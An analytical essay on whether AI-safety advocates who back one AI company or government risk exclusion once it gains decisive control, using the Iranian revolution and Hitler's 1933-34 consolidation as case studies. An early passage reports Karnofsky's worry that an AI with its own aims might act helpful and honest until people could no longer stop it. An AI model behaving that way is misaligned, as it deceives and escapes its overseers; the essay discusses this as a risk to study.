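# Safety coalitions and their exclusion after one actor gains decisive control over a powerful technology

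## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who fear a dangerous technology rarely control it. Many of them support one leader, company or government that promises to handle it well. They may offer money, skilled work, votes or their good name, and in return they mostly get a promise about what that actor will do once it is in charge.

Suppose a firm wants to build a chemical plant in a town that is electing a mayor. One candidate is three hundred votes short. A residents' group that worries about leaks can bring her those votes, and she promises the group a say over the plant's safety rules. The group has to deliver the votes before she can keep her promise. Once she has won, it cannot take them back, and she needs it less than she did. She may well keep her promise anyway, out of conviction or with an eye on the next election. Political scientists call this a commitment problem,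 meaning that a promise made before gaining power is not believable if nobody can enforce it afterwards.

Advocates of AI safety have spent more than a decade supporting particular AI companies, and lately particular governments, under arrangements that resemble the residents' bargain. The question is whether they should expect to be excluded, as the residents were, if one of those allies gains decisive control over AI. Answering it requires defining some terms.

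### Allies, control and exclusion

A safety coalition consists of the people and groups who support an actor because they expect it to handle a dangerous technology more carefully than its rivals would. This is a working label, not an established term. Leicht's *The Flood*, an essay on AI politics, instead uses "the AI safety coalition" to mean a political movement that backs candidates. Members of a safety coalition as defined here need not belong to one organisation or even like each other. They can include a foundation that gives the actor a grant and an engineer who works for the actor because she thinks it is more careful than other employers.

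The lead actor is the leader, company or government that the coalition backs. It has decisive control once it can keep power, or the technology, without its allies' consent. This requires far less than a "decisive strategic advantage", which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A mayor with a safe majority has decisive control of a town hall. A chief executive whom no board can dismiss has decisive control of a company, even if several rivals keep that company far from controlling AI. Control of a company is easy to confuse with control of the technology, but an ally can lose its say inside a company years before anyone controls AI.

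Leverage or an outside enforcer can protect an ally after that point. Leverage is something the lead actor still needs and the ally can withhold, such as labour, money, votes or legitimacy. An outside enforcer is a body outside the lead actor's control, such as a court, that can hold it to a promise. The residents' group had leverage until polling day but never had an enforcer. Some forms of leverage last longer than others. An ally can no longer withhold a vote or a grant once it has given it, but a researcher keeps some leverage for as long as the employer needs more work.

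Exclusion means that an ally loses influence over decisions. It has four degrees: the ally is ignored on policy, cut off from information, removed from posts, or punished. In the town, the mayor might first hear the residents out but ignore what they said when she writes the plant's rules. Later she stops sending them the inspection reports, so they no longer know what to object to. Then she dismisses their member from the plant's safety board. In the worst case, she sues the group or has its leaders arrested. The degrees rise in severity, but a lead actor need not follow that order. Outsiders see dismissals and punishments far more easily than ignored advice or withheld information, so a history built from public records will tend to miss the mild cases.

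### Why people who fear AI support a company that builds it

The central fear is that companies will build AI systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make them reliably do what their makers intend. Developers train these systems on data and then test how they behave, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence when the system has something to gain by behaving well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at the AI company Anthropic, discussed this problem in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He argued that an AI with aims of its own might do best by being helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, and acting only once nobody could stop it. Advocates also fear that AI will help people make biological weapons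 or help a small group seize power. Competition makes these dangers worse, because a company that stops to check its work may lose ground to one that doesn't.

Some advocates who believe this oppose every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable models. Many others decided to fund, join or advise one of them. Their reasoning dates from when the field was a few dozen people arguing on forums and in meeting rooms.

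In October 2013 Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, questioned the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that had worked on AI safety longer than almost anyone. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a safe AI itself or to publish work that others could use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had little faith in publishing. He did not expect to be able to show MIRI's results to an arbitrary project thirty years later and make its AI safe. He thought the builders, at MIRI or elsewhere, would need to have worked with extreme care from the start. Steinhardt disagreed, arguing that the more technical safety research people did beforehand, the later in the process a builder could add it. On Yudkowsky's view, safety depended almost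 entirely on who built the AI, while on Steinhardt's, safety researchers could supply several builders without depending on any one of them.

Sam Altman reached the question of who builds AI through a shorter argument. In May 2015, months before OpenAI launched, he told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

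By 2017 MIRI had a description of the project it hoped for. A colleague of Yudkowsky's quotes it in the comments beneath Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), itself a 2017 text that MIRI published five years late. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The project would need:

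- tight security, and research results kept inside the project;
- a trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good;
- the habit of looking for hidden flaws in its own assumptions;
- enough resources, and a heavy priority on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend;
- a lead over competitors large enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.

MIRI added that it did not believe any existing project met all these conditions. With hindsight, the trustworthy command is the striking condition. MIRI listed it as a quality a project should have, like funding or security, and included no outside body that could make the command keep its promises.

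The first large grant came the same year. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) sets out the case for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, under an arrangement in which Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and comparatively little from the money. It also counted OpenAI's significant funding from elsewhere in the grant's favour, but a threat to stop paying carries little weight with a grantee that has other donors. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI chiefly gained the public endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety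 work, rather than money. Hoffman inferred this from the size of the grant and OpenAI's other resources, and cites no OpenAI document that confirms it.

By the early 2020s, safety advocates had another reason to avoid a general campaign against AI companies. Such a campaign would do the most harm to the companies that cared what advocates thought of them, and would let companies that did not care take the lead. It would also risk the jobs, research money and early access to models that the friendlier companies provided.

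In his 2025 version of the argument, Karnofsky talks much less about a single winner. He denies that the companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. He told 80,000 Hours that too many of them want to race, and that if everyone who shares his worries quit the industry, progress would slow only slightly. He argues that a competitive developer can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, push rivals to compete for staff by being responsible, and show the world what powerful models actually do. He acknowledges that he is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that restraint might have spread between companies around 2019 to 2021, when only a handful led the field and their leaders were more anxious. Karnofsky agreed in part, but thought the effect would have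 been moderate and the delay less useful than one today. Neither view can be tested, but if Karnofsky is right, advocates who stay outside the industry give up influence and do little to delay progress.

People disagree about how many followed this reasoning. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on the community's plans as of 2024, lists heavy investment in Anthropic among them, partly to gain a "seat at the table". A commenter replied that this was the plan of one Berkeley research hub, Constellation, not of the whole field. The retrospective's second part judges that Anthropic now takes a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that the community hardly exists independently of it. Readers objected to that too, pointing to the many organisations that work on policy, forecasting and public opinion. The talent estimate is one insider's impression and is not based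 on a head count.

Other advocates have turned to different approaches. By January 2024, MIRI, where much of the early thinking about the careful project developed, expected to give policy and public communication a higher priority than research (MIRI, 2024). *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence by a decade. That plan relies on states, which can also stop needing their allies.

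### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare a revolution, a coalition cabinet and a software company, which seem to have little in common. The comparison covers only bargaining positions and implies nothing about the character or aims of the people involved.

1. What did the allies contribute? The kind matters as much as the amount, because some contributions are used up at once and others the lead actor needs again every week.
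2. What did the lead actor promise them? A clause in a constitution differs from a friendly conversation, and a good many quarrels turn out to concern a promise that one side thinks it never made.
3. Who could enforce the promise? The answer may be a court, an army, a board of directors or nobody. A board counts as an outside enforcer only if the lead actor cannot replace its members.
4. What changed when control became decisive? This needs a date, or at least a period, and a comparison of how the lead actor treated its allies before and after.
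5. What did the allies keep? They might hold on to their posts, their access to information or some part of the policy they wanted, and occasionally to nothing but their liberty.

Arguments about exclusion most easily go wrong on the fourth question. When allies lose influence after a victory, the victory may have caused the loss, or it may have happened anyway.

One such reason is an honest change of mind. A company may promise to halt work under certain conditions and later conclude, on new evidence, that halting would do harm. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that any promise a company makes may later look, at least in someone's judgement, like one it should not have made. He advised listeners to judge a company on its whole record or else to trust no AI company. This is reasonable, but a lead actor that no longer needed to keep its word would say the same thing, so its treatment of its allies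 is better evidence than its stated reason. If the allies still see the same reports, hold the same posts and sometimes win arguments, then a reversal they dislike is an argument they lost. If the reversal comes along with closed meetings and a dismissed safety director, the new evidence probably isn't the whole explanation. It is hardest to establish whether the lead actor would have made the same change while it still depended on its allies, which private letters and emails occasionally show but public statements almost never do.

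Voluntary exit, conversely, can be mistaken for exclusion. An ally may leave for better pay or a better idea, or because it no longer believes in the plan. But people also resign because they have been ignored. Such a departure counts as exclusion only where there is evidence that the ally had lost its influence before it left. The resignation is then a result of first- or second-degree exclusion, not a separate degree. An ally may also keep its leverage after leaving. The researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic took with them the skills that had made them valuable allies, and became a competitor, whereas a foundation that has already spent its grant cannot take that money elsewhere.

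## Iran, 1979 to 1983: a broad revolutionary coalition removed in stages

In February 1979 an uprising led by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini brought down the Iranian monarchy of Mohammad Reza Shah Pahlavi. Khomeini, a senior Shia cleric, had returned that month after more than fourteen years in exile. Communists, liberals, guerrillas and rival clerics had all supported him, though they agreed on little beyond removing the Shah. By the end of 1983 Khomeini's followers ran the state, and only one small liberal party outside their ranks could still operate openly.

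These allies were not a safety coalition, since no dangerous technology was at stake. They faced the same commitment problem, though.

### Who backed Khomeini, and what they expected

Salehi and Tavana (2026), in *The Role of Events and Power Struggle*, reconstruct the groups' positions largely from the newspapers and communiqués of the time. The main ones were these:

- The Freedom Movement, religious liberals under Mehdi Bazargan, brought experience of administration, which the clerics lacked. They expected lay specialists to govern and the clergy to keep to a limited role.
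- The National Front, an older nationalist movement, joined Bazargan's cabinet and wanted a democratic republic under the rule of law.
- The Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, had a national organisation. It shared the clerics' hostility to the United States and expected Khomeini to replace the liberals with the left before long.
- The Fedaian were Marxist guerrillas, and the Mojahedin were guerrillas who combined Marxism with Islam. Both brought armed militants and young supporters, and both wanted a social revolution with elected councils. The Mojahedin addressed Khomeini as "our dear father".
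- Several senior clerics lent the revolution their religious authority. Ayatollah Shariatmadari, whom most people in the north-western region of Azarbaijan followed, wanted the clergy to advise governments and stay out of daily politics. Ayatollah Taleqani had friends among both the liberals and the Mojahedin.

Khomeini had broad support among the demonstrators, at least half of whom carried his picture by Bazargan's estimate. His closest followers also controlled over 8,000 mosques and religious halls. But Salehi and Tavana argue that no group could have taken control of the state alone in early 1979, and Khomeini needed people who could run ministries.

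Khomeini's promises to his allies were mostly general. Kadivar, in *Ayatollah Khomeini's Political Theory & Public Interest*, summarises the interviews Khomeini gave around the time of his stay in Paris in 1978. In them, he described a republic like France's, in which citizens could criticise and impeach their rulers, and said that clerics would supervise and guide without governing. Jarvis (2015) writes in *Leftists as political opposition in Iran*, an undergraduate thesis, that leftists and moderates assumed he would fade into the background after the victory.

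In a referendum at the end of March 1979, 98.2 per cent of voters chose an "Islamic Republic", though nobody had yet defined the term. The Tudeh and the Mojahedin supported it. The Fedaian boycotted the referendum because the ballot offered no alternative, and by doing so lost their chance to take part in legal politics.

### A second government beside the first

Khomeini made Bazargan prime minister in February. The Revolutionary Council, which Khomeini had set up in January, held supreme decision-making and legislative authority, and the cabinet carried out its decisions. According to Iran Chamber Society, a website on Iranian history, Bazargan and his liberal colleagues left the council to form the cabinet. Khomeini's aides from Paris and protégés of his clerical associates took their council seats.

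Other institutions grew up in parallel. Armed local committees policed neighbourhoods and made arrests. Revolutionary courts tried officials of the old regime. Clerics close to Khomeini founded the Islamic Republican Party, and in May Khomeini authorised the Revolutionary Guard, a military force loyal to the clerical leaders. Its founders wanted it to counterbalance the regular army and fight leftist guerrillas. A new foundation took over the assets of the Shah's family, and a construction corps did the same with rural work from government departments.

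Each of these bodies let Khomeini's circle provide for itself something it had depended on others to supply. Once the Guard and the committees could provide force, the clerics could use it without the prime minister's consent. Bazargan remained prime minister, but the post lost its power, so nobody had to dismiss him.

Bazargan did resist, and the revolutionary courts stopped work on 14 March at his insistence. They resumed on 6 April under rules that left them answerable to the Revolutionary Council and Khomeini, and the next day they executed Amir Abbas Hoveida, the Shah's prime minister for twelve years. In July Bazargan tried exchanging members with the council. Four of its clerics joined the government, and he and three ministers joined the council. The clerics gained posts in the interior, education and defence ministries, and the quarrels continued.

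### The assembly that the allies demanded

In June 1979 the provisional government published a draft constitution that provided for a strong president and gave the clergy little role in the state. Khomeini accepted it. He even proposed putting it straight to a referendum, without the approval of the elected assembly he had promised.

His allies refused and insisted on an elected assembly. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Constitution of the Islamic Republic* names Bazargan and Abolhassan Banisadr, one of the aides from Paris, as the men who insisted. Iran Chamber Society's *Consolidation of the Revolution* attributes the demand mainly to the parties of the left, with Shariatmadari's support. The two accounts are compatible, since one describes pressure from inside the government and the other from outside it. Taleqani expected the clergy to form only a small part of the assembly.

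*The Legitimation of the Clergy's Right to Rule in the Iranian Constitution* (Saffari, 1993) describes the election of an assembly that was originally planned to have 350 members. Radical clerics persuaded Khomeini to propose forty, and after protests the two sides settled on 73. A small assembly favoured whoever had the best national network, which the Islamic Republican Party had through the mosques. The party also included nine smaller parties on its list, while its opponents stood separately. In Kurdistan, only about 82,000 of more than a million eligible people voted. The party and its partners won over two-thirds of the seats.

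The new majority rewrote the draft around Khomeini's doctrine of the guardianship of the jurist. Followers of the main branch of Shia Islam believe that their twelfth imam, or rightful leader, has been in hiding since the ninth century. Khomeini taught that until the imam returns, an expert in Islamic law should hold political authority in his place. Rahmatollah Moqaddam Maraghe'i, a liberal member, objected that "after our triumph a few want to dispose of their partners". Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti, the party's chairman, cut off the debate. In September, Article 5 passed by 53 votes to eight, with four abstentions.

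Later articles put the jurist in command of the armed forces and let him choose half of the council that vetted legislation. Naser Makarem Shirazi, a cleric who had voted for Article 5 without reservations, now begged the assembly to stop. He and his fellow moderates could not limit the office they had helped to establish.

Saffari calls the demand for an assembly a grave tactical mistake, and in hindsight the allies would have had a much better text without one. Whether the text would have saved them is less clear. By June the Guard, the courts and the committees already existed, and the draft gave the liberals no means of controlling them. In October most of the cabinet signed a letter asking Khomeini to dissolve the assembly, and he apparently refused. (Much of what is known about that letter comes from statements that one of Bazargan's advisers made in prison.)

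### Allies against allies

The removals overlapped, and at most stages some of the remaining allies helped. In August 1979, as the assembly began its work, the revolutionary prosecutor banned the left-wing newspaper Ayandegan. Partisans with clubs broke up a protest rally and forced the Mojahedin out of their headquarters. Within two weeks the authorities had banned another forty-one papers. Bazargan endorsed the closures, according to Salehi and Tavana, instead of defending the victims as fellow members of the coalition.

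The left gave Bazargan no more support. Marxists saw his cabinet as a middle-class government too friendly to capitalism and the United States, and most sided with the clerics against it. When students loyal to Khomeini seized the American embassy on 4 November and held its staff hostage, the Mojahedin celebrated it as an anti-imperialist uprising. Bazargan, who had wanted to keep ties with Washington, resigned shortly afterwards. Each group had treated its nearest rival as the greater danger. Formal models of coalitions help to explain why they failed to unite.

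The hostage crisis also made disagreement riskier. Khomeini called the seizure a second revolution, greater than the first, and anyone who favoured normal relations with the United States could now appear to side with an enemy. The left suffered too, because the clerics had taken over its most popular cause. Iranians voted on the new constitution in early December, during the crisis.

Shariatmadari opposed that constitution and warned that it would open the way to dictatorship. His followers briefly took control of Tabriz, the main city of Azarbaijan, before he withdrew his support, probably because he feared civil war. The Guard then put down the revolt. The Abdorrahman Boroumand Center's *The Clash of the Ayatollahs* describes a bloody six-week standoff. The Mojahedin also disliked the constitution and boycotted the vote, but that same December they announced Khomeini as their candidate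 for president.

Voters elected Banisadr president in January 1980. He had missed the vote on Article 5, supposedly because of illness, but Saffari suspects that he was protecting his place as Khomeini's adviser. In April, fourteen months before he needed allies himself, he spoke in favour of the "Cultural Revolution", which closed the universities for about three years and purged students and professors from rival groups.

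Iraq invaded in September 1980. The war's effect on dissent is hard to separate from the effect of the hostage crisis, but the war clearly strengthened the case for unity. MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East, reported at the end of the revolution's third year that the Tudeh and the larger wing of the Fedaian still supported Khomeini. Besides political survival, they cited his opposition to imperialism and the need for maximum unity against counter-revolution.

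In May 1981 Khomeini turned against Banisadr, and in June parliament impeached him. The first draft of the constitution had no provision for impeaching a president. *Building the Islamic State* (Randjbar-Daemi 2013) traces the impeachment clause to a request from the small Toilers' Party. Banisadr expected the army or the civil service to resist his removal, but neither did. MERIP gives two explanations for the timing. The Islamic Republican Party may have feared that Khomeini would soon die and wanted the fight while he was alive, or the feud may simply have stopped the government from functioning.

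### From dismissal to punishment

On 20 June 1981 large crowds protested in Tehran and other cities, and many people died in clashes with the Guard. Eight days later a bomb killed Beheshti and more than seventy others at the headquarters of the Islamic Republican Party. A second bomb, in August, killed the new president and prime minister. Nobody claimed either bombing. The government blamed the Mojahedin, who claimed a series of later assassinations. Amnesty International documented 2,946 executions in the twelve months after the impeachment, a figure Iran Chamber Society regards as an undercount.

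The Mojahedin's lost usefulness as allies cannot fully explain what happened to them, since most governments would have fought an armed rebellion like theirs. But Khomeini's supporters had driven them from their offices almost two years before the rebellion began.

The coalition that might have protected these groups formed in Paris in 1981, after Banisadr and the Mojahedin leader Masoud Rajavi escaped there together. The main Kurdish party and a liberal front joined them, but by then none of them held anything in Tehran that Khomeini needed. The smaller wing of the Fedaian still refused to join, saying that Banisadr represented the bourgeoisie.

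In April 1982 the authorities arrested Sadeq Qotbzadeh, a former foreign minister and another aide from the Paris days, for plotting against the state. They later executed him. They also implicated Shariatmadari in the plot. A clerical association voted to strip Shariatmadari of his religious rank, which was unprecedented, and the government put him under house arrest.

The Tudeh was the last group the government removed. It had declared its loyalty to Khomeini and backed the clerics against the liberals and the rest of the left. The government nevertheless began closing its publications in June 1981, and officials called its members foreign agents as relations with the Soviet Union worsened over the war with Iraq and the Soviet presence in Afghanistan. In February 1983 the government arrested the party's leader, Noureddin Kianouri, along with other members of its central committee and more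 than a thousand party members. Kianouri confessed on television to spying. The party's loyalty had helped it survive about twenty months longer than the Mojahedin. The quarrel with the Soviet Union may well explain the timing of the arrests, but by then no other group was left to object.

### Deception or opportunity?

Some historians and many of those who lost power believe that Khomeini intended clerical rule all along and hid it until he was strong enough. The best evidence for this view is Kadivar's chronology. In lectures published in 1970, Khomeini held that no public decision was valid without a jurist's approval. From 1977 until the summer of 1979, when he needed the widest support, he did not use the term "guardianship of the jurist". Arjomand, in *Constitution-Making in Islamic Iran*, likewise treats theocracy as Khomeini's declared aim.

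But Khomeini had declared his aim of clerical rule. Saffari notes that his writings on it circulated widely, although few people outside the seminaries discussed them, and that opposition leaders put off debate about it to keep a united front against the Shah. Bazargan's party later admitted that most of the opposition had paid the doctrine very little attention.

The draft constitution is the main evidence against the view that Khomeini hid a fixed plan. It left out the supreme jurist, yet he offered the country an immediate vote on it, which he would hardly have done if he had such a plan. Saffari finds the offer baffling and suggests that Khomeini thought his authority did not depend on a constitution. Randjbar-Daemi shows that Khomeini did object to an earlier version in private, but to points such as an article that might look communist and the low position of senior clerics in a list.

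Abrahamian (1993), in *Khomeinism*, sees Khomeini's politics in general as pragmatic and "even opportunistic" populism, driven more by immediate needs than by scripture. Delkhasteh (2007), in *Islamic Discourses of Power and Freedom in the Iranian Revolution, 1979-81*, argues that dictatorship was avoidable and blames it on disunity among the democrats, wasted opportunities, particular decisions and international events. He relies heavily on interviews with Banisadr and his circle, who have an interest in believing the contest was winnable.

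The order of events better fits the view that Khomeini removed his allies as opportunities arose than the view that he followed a plan. He had long believed that jurists should rule, but there is little sign that he had a timetable for removing each ally. The distinction mattered less to the allies, because even if he had meant what he said in Paris, they had no way to hold him to it in 1981.

### The five questions

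1. **What did the allies contribute?** They gave demonstrators, administrators, religious endorsement and a common front against the Shah. Victory used up most of this. Administrative skill lasted longer, until the clerics had institutions and experience of their own.

2. **What did the lead actor promise?** Khomeini promised a republic, free speech, clergy who would only supervise, and an elected assembly to approve the constitution. He kept the last promise in a reduced form, and it hurt the people who had insisted on it.

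3. **Who could enforce the promise?** In practice, nobody could. The final constitution banned torture, and the Tudeh had asked for protection against it in 1979. Randjbar-Daemi writes that the party's leaders succumbed to torture and forced confession less than four years later.

4. **What changed when control became decisive?** Control came in steps between August 1979, when the clerics won the assembly, and June 1981, when the army let Banisadr fall. In March 1979 Bazargan could still get the revolutionary courts suspended. By October Khomeini could turn down most of the cabinet. War, rebellion and the Soviet quarrel also shaped the later removals.

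5. **What did the allies keep?** Bazargan's party survived, barely. In 1983 attackers struck its headquarters and assaulted two of its members on the floor of parliament. Some of the allies' ideas did better than the allies themselves. The left's hostility to the United States became state policy, and parliament went on using a power to summon individual ministers that the National Front had proposed in 1979.

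## Germany, 1933 to 1934: conservative partners who expected to control the chancellor

Khomeini's allies had crowds, militants and newspapers, but few of them ever commanded armed men. Adolf Hitler's partners began with far more power. When he became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, conservatives held the presidency, the army high command and nine of the twelve cabinet seats. By August 1934 nobody in Germany could lawfully remove him, and his partners had signed or voted for many of the measures that led to this.

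Hitler's conservative partners wanted an authoritarian state and hoped that he would supply the voters for it. They were not a safety coalition. The comparison concerns only how restraints fail and does not imply that anyone in a later case has similar aims.

### The bargain of January 1933

Since 1930 German chancellors had governed more and more through the emergency decrees of the president, Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal. His circle liked ruling without parliament but had little popular support. The Nazis were the largest party, but their share of the vote fell from 37.4 per cent in July 1932 to 33.1 per cent in November, according to figures from the Deutscher Bundestag, today's German parliament.

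In *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, Beck and Jones describe two plans for using the Nazis. General Kurt von Schleicher, chancellor from December 1932, wanted Nazis in the government because he thought responsibility would moderate them, but he would not accept Hitler as chancellor. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor and once Schleicher's protégé, negotiated with Hitler without Schleicher's knowledge.

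Papen and Hitler met on 4 January 1933 at a private house in Cologne. According to the host's later account, included in the online source collection German History in Documents and Images, Hitler offered ministries to Papen's followers if they supported his policy, which included removing all Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions. The two men agreed in principle. By the end of the month Hindenburg had dropped Schleicher and appointed Hitler chancellor, with Papen as vice-chancellor. Alfred Hugenberg, a media owner who led the conservative German National People's Party (DNVP), became minister for both the economy and agriculture.

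The partners relied on several restraints:

- In the cabinet, the only Nazis besides Hitler were Wilhelm Frick, at the interior ministry, and Hermann Göring, who had no national department.
- In Prussia, by far the largest German state, Papen headed the government as commissioner.
- In the Reichstag, the national parliament, the Nazis held only about a third of the seats.
- The president could dismiss the chancellor, and emergency decrees needed his signature.
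- The president also commanded the army, and he trusted the new defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg.

Papen boasted that within two months he and his fellow conservatives would push Hitler so far into a corner that he would squeak, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler with his Cabinet (January 30, 1933)*. Time's *GERMANY* also described the cabinet as, at first glance, full of safeguards against Hitler, and the New York Times reported a general view of him as the prisoner of Papen, Hugenberg and the generals.

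### The police

The conservatives' plan to restrain Hitler through control of Prussia failed before the cabinet met. The Hawera Star's *NEW CABINET OF GERMANY* (1933), a New Zealand paper's reprint of a London dispatch, reported that Hitler at first turned down Papen's offer because Papen wanted to be commissioner for Prussia himself, a post that carried control of two-thirds of the German police. In the settlement Papen kept the title, but Göring, who by cabinet seat alone would have ranked among the weakest ministers, became Prussia's acting interior minister and took charge of its police. The historian Volker Ullrich, in *Adolf Hitler*, calls this an important precondition of the dictatorship.

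On the night of 27 February, fire gutted the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree (full text in German History in Documents and Images, *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*). It suspended personal liberty, free expression and the rights of assembly and association "until further notice", and let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. Franz Gürtner, the conservative justice minister, countersigned it. Police and auxiliaries from the Nazi paramilitary forces, the SA and SS, arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats. The conservative partners had expected Hindenburg's power to sign decrees to restrain Hitler, but the decree he signed freed Göring's police from most legal limits.

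### An election that made the partners dispensable

*Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 2010) contains the minutes of the first cabinet meetings. On 30 January Hitler wanted a new election. Hugenberg preferred to suppress the Communist Party, which would give the coalition a majority in the existing Reichstag. The next day Papen proposed making the coming election the last and never returning to parliamentary government. Hitler promised this, and also that the result would not change the make-up of the cabinet. This seemed to secure the partners' ministries whatever the voters decided, but it depended on Hitler keeping his word.

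Germans voted on 5 March. The Deutscher Bundestag's figures give the shares, and Morsey the seats:

| Party | Share, November 1932 | Share, March 1933 | Seats, March 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazis | 33.1% | 43.9% | 288 |
| DNVP | 8.7% | 8.0% | 53 |
| Centre (Catholic) | 11.9% | 11.3% | 73 |
| Social Democrats | 20.4% | 18.3% | 120 |
| Communists | 16.9% | 12.3% | 81 |

The Nazis held 288 of 647 seats, so they still needed the DNVP for a majority. But the government kept the Communist deputies out of the Reichstag, which left 566 members. The historian Konrad Repgen, in an extract that Morsey includes, points out that the Nazis now had a majority on their own.

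Hugenberg himself had asked for the Communists to be suppressed. On the November election figures, this would have suited him, leaving the Nazis with about 40 per cent of the remaining vote and the coalition with just over half. After the March election, suppressing the Communists meant that the Nazis no longer needed his party for a majority.

### The Enabling Act

The cabinet next sought the power to make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. An act granting this power needed a two-thirds majority. On 15 March Hugenberg asked his colleagues whether the president would have a part in making the new laws. Otto Meissner, who ran Hindenburg's office, replied that this was unnecessary and that the president would not ask for it.

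A letter from the justice ministry the next day shows that Gürtner and Papen both considered the president's involvement essential, and that Papen had decided to press for it. On 20 March the cabinet nevertheless approved a draft that left it out, and Papen then put his name to the motion that brought the bill before the Reichstag. Edmund Forschbach, a DNVP politician, recalled in 1978 that Hugenberg had told him just before the vote that he had tried everything, that only Gürtner had supported him, and that he could do nothing when Hindenburg himself wanted it this way. Forschbach was speaking forty-five years later, but his account fits the minutes. Gürtner, Papen and Hugenberg all wanted the president involved, but none of them would delay the law to secure this.

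Arnold Brecht, a former senior civil servant, later counted five limits in the Act. It gave its powers to the cabinet, not to Hitler personally, and would lapse if another cabinet replaced "the present" one. It was to expire after four years. Laws made under it could not affect the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber representing the states, or the president's powers.

Otto Schmidt-Hannover, a DNVP deputy, explained in 1959 why his party had accepted moving legislation from the Reichstag into the cabinet. The party's fifty-odd deputies were powerless in the Reichstag, while the Nazis were a minority in the cabinet, so the change seemed to strengthen Hugenberg. He could get his way if the other non-Nazi ministers backed him, and otherwise he could threaten to resign, which would work as a kind of veto. Schmidt-Hannover admitted that events soon made this purely theoretical.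 The plan assumed that ministers would vote against Hitler, but five days before the draft came up they had not even backed Hugenberg over the president's role.

It also assumed that a resignation would have legal consequences. On 15 March Frick had considered making the law depend on the cabinet's existing composition. The final wording referred only to one cabinet replacing another, and left open whether losing a single minister would count. Leaders of the Centre Party noticed the problem on 22 March and wanted the phrase clarified, particularly with regard to individuals, but nobody changed it.

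The Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933 in a Berlin opera house. USHMM's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag* records that the Nazi leadership had sent in SS men to intimidate the other parties. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The Centre supported it in return for assurances about the churches, the states and basic rights. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933*, the government did not keep most of these assurances.

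On those numbers, the DNVP and the Centre could have stopped the Act together, but neither could have done so alone if everyone else had voted the same way. Hitler would probably not have accepted the defeat. Göring had already told a cabinet meeting attended by Hugenberg and Papen that, if necessary, the government could reach two-thirds by sending some Social Democrats out of the hall.

### The last restraints

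Nazi violence now reached the conservatives' officials. In *The Fateful Alliance*, Beck (2008) describes pervasive lawlessness and incessant conflict between the coalition partners in the months up to July 1933. In late June Hugenberg finally used his veto by resigning, and the DNVP dissolved itself. Despite this, the Enabling Act stayed in force, and on 14 July the cabinet used it to ban every party except the Nazis. Brecht regarded that as a flagrant breach of the Act's limits.

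No court enforced those limits. In 1957 West Germany's constitutional court held that the Enabling Act itself had been invalid under the Weimar constitution, but that the new distribution of powers had in fact become established.

That left the president and the army. According to Beck and Jones, the SA, under Ernst Röhm, began to talk of a "second revolution" that would redistribute property, and Röhm planned to merge the SA and the regular army into a people's army. This alarmed both the wealthy and the generals. On 17 June 1934 Papen voiced their fears in a speech at the University of Marburg and called for a conservative revolution in place of the Nazi one.

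On 30 June Hitler began a purge of the SA leadership and of conservatives who had conspired to remove him from office. The killings continued into July. The dead included Schleicher and Edgar Jung, who had written Papen's speech and had tried, through Papen, to save the president's right to sign laws in March 1933. The army did not intervene and had little reason to, since Hitler was destroying its main rival, the SA.

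Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934. The cabinet merged his office with the chancellorship, although the Enabling Act barred any change to the president's powers. This gave Hitler command of the army and the only office that could have dismissed him.

Several partners kept their careers, but they no longer used their offices against Hitler. Papen survived and became Hitler's envoy in Vienna. The conservative finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, stayed in his post until 1945.

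### Seats and commands

Historians disagree about which moment was decisive. In the extracts that Morsey collects, Albert Schwarz treats the fire decree as the main break and the Enabling Act as secondary. Joachim Fest argues that the Act freed Hitler from both the president's decrees and his conservative partners. Georg May thinks the Act gave him no power he had not held since January. The disagreement is partly about which restraint matters most. Hitler controlled most of the police within days and legislation by late March, but until his death only Hindenburg had the legal power to dismiss him.

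As in Iran, the lead actor removed the restraints in stages. Khomeini's followers built a second government, while Hitler, who also had a large private force, took over much of the existing state through documents that his conservative partners signed. Until late March 1933, the law required the conservatives' consent and they could refuse it, a power that the Iranian liberals mostly lacked. Each time the conservatives consented, refusing the next time became more dangerous and less likely to work.

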